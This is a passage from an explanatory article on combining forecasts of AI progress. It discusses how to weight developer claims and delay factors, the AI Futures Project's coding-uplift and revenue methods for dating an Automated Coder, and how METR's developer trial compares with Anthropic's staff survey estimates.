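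Independent forecasters also use company data. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff, and its November forecasts relied heavily on Anthropic's internal figures. Averaging these forecasts with Anthropic's own date would count Anthropic's evidence twice. Forecasters rely on one another too. Daniel Kokotajlo set one of his August estimates partly by deferring to Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, so a poll of the three would not give three independent estimates.

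Averaging two forecasts helps less when their evidence overlaps. If the forecasts have equally large errors and the correlation between the errors is $\rho$, the average has a typical error $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ times as large as either forecast's. With independent errors, that is 71%. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 95%, so the second forecast adds little. Sarma and colleagues are somewhat reassured that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates. They describe these methods as independent, but researchers who answer surveys and traders who bet on AI have seen many of the same benchmark results.

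The weight of a developer's claim should depend on what it adds to the public capability trends. A claim based on an unreleased model, a new training method or a signed power contract should get its own weight. If the developer can't name any such evidence, the claim should get very little weight.

### How much weight a claim deserves

Statisticians usually estimate the weights for combining forecasts from past forecasts and their outcomes. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) does this for forecasts of when weather events will happen, and notes that people sometimes set the weight to one half instead. Weather forecasters have many past cases to learn from, but only a handful of AI developers' timeline claims have reached their predicted dates. Elaborate weights would therefore mostly fit noise, and equal weights are a sensible starting point.

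With logarithmic pooling and equal spreads, the pooled median is $10.4^{w} \times 20^{1-w}$ months, where $w$ is the weight on the forecast with the 10.4-month median. The weights below are rough suggestions, not estimates, and a forecaster can adjust them by judgement.

| The developer's claim | Weight on the claim | Pooled median |
|---|---|---|
| Testable, due within months, with data that outsiders have checked | 75% | 12.2 months |
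| Testable and due within months, but unchecked | 50% | 14.4 months |
| Vague, or from a speaker with a poor record | 25% | 17.0 months |
| Vague, unchecked and based mainly on public trends | 10% | 18.7 months |

Claims about the more distant future should also get less weight, because a developer's head start is only a few months. For a claim about AI in three years, a weight of 10–25% seems generous unless the company can point to something outsiders lack.

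Forecasters should measure the delay from the day of the claim. A delay factor of three then moves OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher from March 2028 to January 2033. Someone who applied the same factor in December 2026 to the 15 months still remaining would get September 2030. Repeating this every month would shrink the allowance for delay until none was left in March 2028. A new forecast from OpenAI would justify measuring from a later date, but the passage of time alone would not.

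Vague wording can affect a combined forecast more than the choice of pooling method. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt took Anthropic to mean a 50% chance and gave 6% himself. Averaging the probabilities gives 28%, while averaging the log odds gives 20%. If Anthropic meant 25%, which some of its wording would fit, the average probability falls to about 16%. Wording is at least as much of a problem in surveys, where Sarma and colleagues report that rephrasing a question about the same milestone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

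A speaker's record can also change the weight. Greenblatt did better than Amodei on the 90% prediction, by a Bayes factor of about 2.3, so someone who had trusted them equally would then give Amodei a weight of about 30%. But a forecaster who has already multiplied Amodei's dates by a delay factor shouldn't also cut his weight for the same late prediction, because that would count one mistake twice. The weight should reflect faults that a delay factor can't correct, such as changing the definition of a milestone after the fact.

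Outside checks help most with facts. When METR examined Anthropic's internal data, it confirmed that progress had sped up, but it didn't endorse any date for powerful AI. After such a check, a forecaster should trust the company's measured pace much more than before, but its dates only slightly more. This is a good reason to use a forecasting model that takes the measurements as direct inputs.

### Time horizons, coding uplift and revenue

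The AI Futures Project used to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive from METR's time horizons alone, but nobody knows what time horizon such a system would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues therefore added methods based on coding uplift and revenue.

Their favorite is the coding uplift of software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus one. If the uplift today is $U_0$, the uplift at the milestone is $U^*$ and the gain doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

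$$d \times \log_2 \frac{U^* - 1}{U_0 - 1} \text{ months.}$$

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for the Automated Coder is May 2028.

This forecast depends much less on the choice of threshold than a forecast based on time horizons does. In the project's full model, the uplift at the milestone is 32, and using that as the threshold instead of 20 adds only three and a half months. Moving the time-horizon threshold from a working month to ten working years adds more than two years, even on the fast trend.

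Of the three measures, revenue is the easiest to track but the least direct. So far, the leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this pattern to guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. If that were $1 trillion a year, Anthropic, starting from $65 billion in September 2026, would reach it in 14 months at tenfold growth a year or 18 months at sixfold growth. The forecasters expected growth to slow and chose five- to sevenfold a year as their central estimate.

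Each forecaster gave the three methods different weights, and the model combined the results in a weighted mixture (linear pooling). The forecasters then adjusted the output by judgement. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. He also cut the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

The final ranges were very different. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 (a 10% chance by then) to April 2030 (a 90% chance), Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

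Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and it made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he guessed the inputs to all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but admitted they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. Lifland had also seen the output of the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs. Having someone else choose the inputs to each method would be a stronger test.

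### A fourfold survey and a trial that found almost nothing

To use coding uplift, the forecasters needed a current estimate, and the available ones differed widely. Anthropic's staff survey gave a factor of about 4 in the spring of 2026, while METR's latest trial implied a factor between 1.04 and 1.2.

METR (2026) began that trial in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed more than 800 tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Among the ten who had taken part in METR's earlier trial, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. Among the 47 new recruits, it cut the time by an estimated 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

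METR considered these figures a likely lower bound. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore tended to miss the developers and tasks that AI would speed up most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis, deliberately used assumptions that favored large speed-ups and still found only about 20%, though no reanalysis can recover data from developers who didn't take part.

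Some of the gap between the trial and the survey arises because they measured different things. The trial timed open-source developers on particular tasks, using the tools of late 2025. Anthropic's staff answered the survey several months later, giving quick impressions of their whole output with a much stronger model.

Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, assumed that the staff had exaggerated, and considered Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for all AI research work. He settled on 2. The table shows how much this choice matters if his other two inputs stay the same.

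| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Source | Date for the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR's new recruits | About May 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |

The survey was more useful for estimating the rate of growth. By the forecasters' reading of Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 went from 0.25 to 3. It doubled about every two months, or every three and a half after a correction for Mythos Preview being unusually far above Anthropic's trend. The growth rate is still right if staff always report three times the true gain, but it is too high if excitement about a new model makes them exaggerate more than before. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time of five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

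The amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce is another check. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code as before. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, a standard economic formula gives an overall uplift of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if coding and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other than the formula assumes. It falls to around 2 if AI needs 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, though not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR agree with the conclusion.

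Events since August suggest that Kokotajlo's compromise was too low. His inputs imply a coding uplift of about 2.5 by early November. METR's findings that month implied that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which by Greenblatt's formula requires staff to work about 3.7 times as fast at everything. That figure ranges from 2.8 to 11 across the exponents Greenblatt considers plausible. The trial probably deserved less influence, because its result was a lower bound rather than an estimate. The survey still doesn't look very reliable, but its answer may have been closer than its critics thought.

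### Weaknesses of a pooled forecast

Delay factors come from very few cases. Amodei's 90% prediction, measured by merged code, took about 2.7 times as long as promised. Eric Schmidt's prediction about mathematics took about 1.2 times as long, and OpenAI's research intern arrived on time by the company's own metrics. The geometric mean of those three is 1.5, but the 95% interval for the true average runs from 0.4 to 5.5. The calculation leaves out predictions that haven't come true yet, such as Elon Musk's, so 1.5 is probably too low.

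Pooling with a weight of one half reduces the effect of an error in the delay factor to its square root. In the example, the pooled median is 11 months if the typical factor is 1 and 19 months if it is 3. That is still a wide range, and only more scored predictions will narrow it.

Developers' past delays also may not continue. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as in its *AI 2027* scenario, and by July it had raised this to about 75% based on more data. For a milestone 23 months into the scenario, the expected delay fell from 12 months to under eight. Developers can also be too cautious, as OpenAI was about AI's scientific discoveries. To allow for this, a forecaster can start the range of delay factors at 0.5 instead of 1. In the example, averaging the probabilities then gives a median of 13.7 months instead of 14.4. The change is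 small because the claim's range becomes wider as well as earlier.

Linear pooling also corrects the weights as time passes, so a forecaster who starts with a poor delay factor will gradually rely on it less. Suppose the milestone in the example still hasn't arrived after 12 months. The chance of this was 37% under the discounted claim and 88% under the trend. The weight on the claim falls from 50% to 29%, and the new median is 19 months after the promise, which is seven more months away.

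The hardest problem is that forecasters can agree on a number but disagree about its causes. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the process by which AI improves AI into stages: better models do more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. Someone who doubts that AI did much of the extra work at Anthropic has to explain the faster progress another way, perhaps by larger gains from each unit of effort. Both explanations fit the same doubling of pace but imply different forecasts. Davidson moved strongly toward earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately toward the view that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power could still hold it back.

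Averages easily hide this kind of disagreement. In August, Lifland gave a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, Halstead gave 60%, and Kokotajlo gave a little under 90%. The average, about two thirds, is fine for a bet on that date, but it leaves out Lifland's 10% chance that the milestone comes after 2070 and doesn't show which evidence would change each person's mind. It is better to publish the separate forecasts and their weights next to the average, with an observation that would change the weights. Sarma and colleagues suggest one that fits Davidson's first stage. They say planners should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's model development in August.
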